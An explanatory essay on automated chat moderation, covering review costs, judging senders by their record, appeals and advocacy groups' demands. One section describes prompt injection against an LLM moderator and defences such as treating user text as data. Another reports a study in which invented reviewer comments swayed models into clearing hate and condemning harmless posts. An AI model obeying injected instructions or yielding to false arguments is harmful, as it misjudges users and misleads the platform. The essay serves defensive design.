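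A large platform cannot have people review every flag. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the 17,925 flags from a million messages would take about 149 hours. At the same error rates, reviewing the flags from Roblox's 6.1 billion daily messages would take about 114,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Human review is therefore best reserved for possible threats, suspensions, appeals, and messages on which good models disagree.

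Milder actions need no extra staff, and they are often the fairest choice when the evidence is uncertain. But they can also make evasion easier, because Bo can learn from a question such as "do you really want to send this?" that the moderator noticed, just as he can from hash marks. Hiding his message without telling him avoids that, but a harmless player whose message was hidden this way wouldn't know there was anything to appeal.

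### Judging senders by their record

Kaushik and Hasan recommend closer review of players who are often blocked, which would continue as those players move from game to game. Developers of Roblox games have asked the platform for this kind of help.

The statistical case is strong. If 5% of these players' messages are harassment, rather than 0.5%, the same moderator's precision rises from 17% to 68%. A slow model or a human reviewer would also find far more abuse per hour in their messages than in a random sample.

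The objection is that the record comes from the same faulty filter. Suppose two players each send 500 harmless messages. The filter wrongly flags 1.5% of the first player's messages, and 3% of the second's because of the second player's dialect. The platform reviews anyone with at least ten flags. If the errors are independent, the first player has about a 22% chance of being reviewed and the second about 93%. Doubling the error rate has more than quadrupled the chance of being treated as a repeat offender. If closer review means a lower threshold, the second player will collect flags even faster.

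Another, simpler objection is that a person should answer only for what they wrote today. A player may have improved, or may share an account with a brother. *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* (Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues) describes how powerless people feel when a platform penalises them without explanation. A hidden record that follows someone from game to game would make that worse.

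A platform can use a player's record to decide who gets a more careful review without using it to decide the verdict. A player whom the filter keeps misreading might even benefit, because a better model or a human reviewer could clear them. This argument is convincing only if the platform counts only violations that a reviewer has confirmed, lets them expire, keeps the threshold the same for everyone, and lets players see and challenge their record.

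The closer review still needs the sender's last few blocked attempts, since a reworded version of a blocked message can be hard to recognise without them. The platform should leave an old suspension out of the prompt, because it isn't evidence about the message itself.

### Text that tries to instruct the moderator

Bo might also try prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction to the moderator in his message. He could, for instance, add a note to his insult claiming that the platform has already approved it. An encoder classifier doesn't follow instructions, though odd text can still cause errors. An LLM moderator may follow the instruction because it receives the rules and Bo's message as one text.

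The main safeguard is to treat everything a user wrote as data. The software can put user text in a separate, clearly marked field, and the policy can state that nothing in that field changes the rules. The field must include names, biographies and earlier messages as well as the line being judged. The software should accept only a fixed set of verdicts from the moderator, which shouldn't be able to change accounts or settings itself.

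None of this is guaranteed to work. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they attacked, so a builder should include injection attempts in the adaptive test. If a message seems to address the moderator, the platform can send it to an encoder and a human reviewer. The platform shouldn't punish the sender automatically, because players also joke about the filter and quote other people's attempts to fool it.

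### False feedback from reviewers

Someone can also influence the moderator after it has reached a verdict. Many platforms let a reviewer comment on the model's decision and then ask the model to reconsider. Lu, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of false comments in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (August 2026). Each model judged a post, received an invented reviewer's comment that argued for the wrong answer, and judged the post again.

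The table shows the share of SBIC posts that each of four models judged correctly, before and after the kind of comment that lowered its accuracy most. SBIC is the collection of posts that imply stereotypes.

| Model | Hateful posts, before | After | Harmless posts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 56% | 90% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 54% | 80% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 38% | 67% | 6% |
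| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 60% | 91% | 30% |

False comments could therefore clear hateful posts and condemn harmless ones. These four models were mostly easier to push towards condemning posts, but Llama 3.1 was easier to push towards clearing them. Models that started with high overall accuracy still lost much of it. GPT-5.1 fell from 84% to 63%, and Gemini from 85% to 44%.

Plausible arguments caused much of the drop in GPT-5.1's accuracy. A comment that merely contradicted the model lowered its accuracy by only about three points. The same kind of comment lowered Gemini's accuracy by 20 points, so some models change correct answers in response to contradiction alone.

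Asking a model to think again didn't restore its accuracy. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell further after a neutral request to reconsider. Lu, Liu and colleagues also told two models, Qwen and Gemma, to ignore the invented comment and assess the posts afresh. Qwen's accuracy on these posts rose from 22% to 44%, still far below its original 76%, and Gemma's rose by only two points. Adding a second invented comment that supported the right answer raised Qwen's overall accuracy to 54%, but mainly because Qwen then called nearly everything hateful, judging only 8% of the harmless posts correctly.

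Outsiders can't normally write reviewers' comments, so this attack needs a dishonest reviewer or a stolen account. The models tested are no longer the newest, and the researchers didn't test appeals from users. But a model handling an appeal is in a similar position, because it has to reconsider a verdict after reading an argument from someone who wants a particular answer. Bo can claim on appeal that his insult was a private joke, and ten of his friends can report Dana for "coded abuse" that she never wrote.

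### Handling an appeal

The safest way to get a fresh judgement is to start a new session with the message, its context and the rule, but without the first verdict or anyone's argument about it. Running the same model again adds little because it will probably give the same answer, so a second opinion should come from a different model or from a person who hasn't seen the first verdict.

The appellant's explanation still matters, because it may contain facts that the log doesn't. If Bo says that 7 is Dana's shirt number, a person can check. That person should form a first view of the message before reading the explanation, then decide the appeal and record the reason under their name or staff number. If the appeal succeeds, the platform should restore the message where that is still useful, lift any penalty and delete the flag from the sender's record.

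Dana also needs a way to appeal when she reports a message and the moderator finds nothing wrong with it. She should be able to explain what the message means and ask a person to review it.

Appeals are a poor measure of how often the moderator is wrong. Suppose users appeal 5% of the 14,925 wrong flags and 2% of the 3,000 correct ones. Reviewers then receive about 806 appeals and, if they make no mistakes, grant 746. The platform could truthfully report that it reversed only 4% of its flags, even though 83% were wrong. To learn the real error rate, it has to check a random sample of all flags, including those nobody appealed.

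### What the EFF and the Oversight Board ask for

Several groups have asked platforms for safeguards of this kind. In July 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published eight recommendations in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026). Automated systems should help human moderators rather than replace them. Users should be able to appeal, supply context and get a prompt decision from a human. Companies should disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias, assess its effect on human rights, and hold outside suppliers to the same standards. The EFF also asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation, and not to dictate platforms' design choices in order to favour or suppress particular speech.

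As evidence of the danger, York and McSherry cite leaked Meta documents in which the company's terrorism detection is said to have "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". This could mean that 77% of the deletions were wrong, which would be a precision of 23%, bad but higher than in the example above. It could also mean that Meta deleted 77% of the nonviolent posts it checked, which would be an extraordinary false positive rate.

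The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, is more willing to let LLMs decide. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI models for moderation. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of human reviewers to disturbing material. But they warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked for regular audits based on actual performance, independent oversight, and publication of Meta's test results across different cultures and conflict zones.

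It is still an open question how platforms should route content, when they should pass it to people, and how they should handle appeals and audits. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), issued in October, invites public comments on these issues. The Board has had confidential early access to Meta's system and will use what it learned in guidance for the whole industry.

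One reply came from CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against antisemitism online. It also supports human oversight, but it is much more concerned about abuse that platforms miss, such as coded language and hateful posts made to look innocent with jokes and disclaimers. It wants moderation to cover usernames and audio as well as posts, and it complains that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against large accounts that repeatedly spread hate. CyberWell would therefore probably welcome closer attention to repeat offenders, as long as this applied to popular accounts too.

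The EFF and CyberWell worry about opposite errors, so moving a threshold to satisfy one will usually disappoint the other. The EFF's appeals are also for people whose posts a platform has removed, so they would not help Dana when the moderator allows an insult.

At the error rates used here, it would be hard to have people decide every appeal. With 806 appeals per million messages, a platform of Roblox's size would receive about 4.9 million appeals a day. It would either have to cut its wrong flags drastically first or limit human review to appeals against suspensions and other serious penalties. The second option is easier, but players could not appeal to a person over a single blocked message, even if that message was a request for help.
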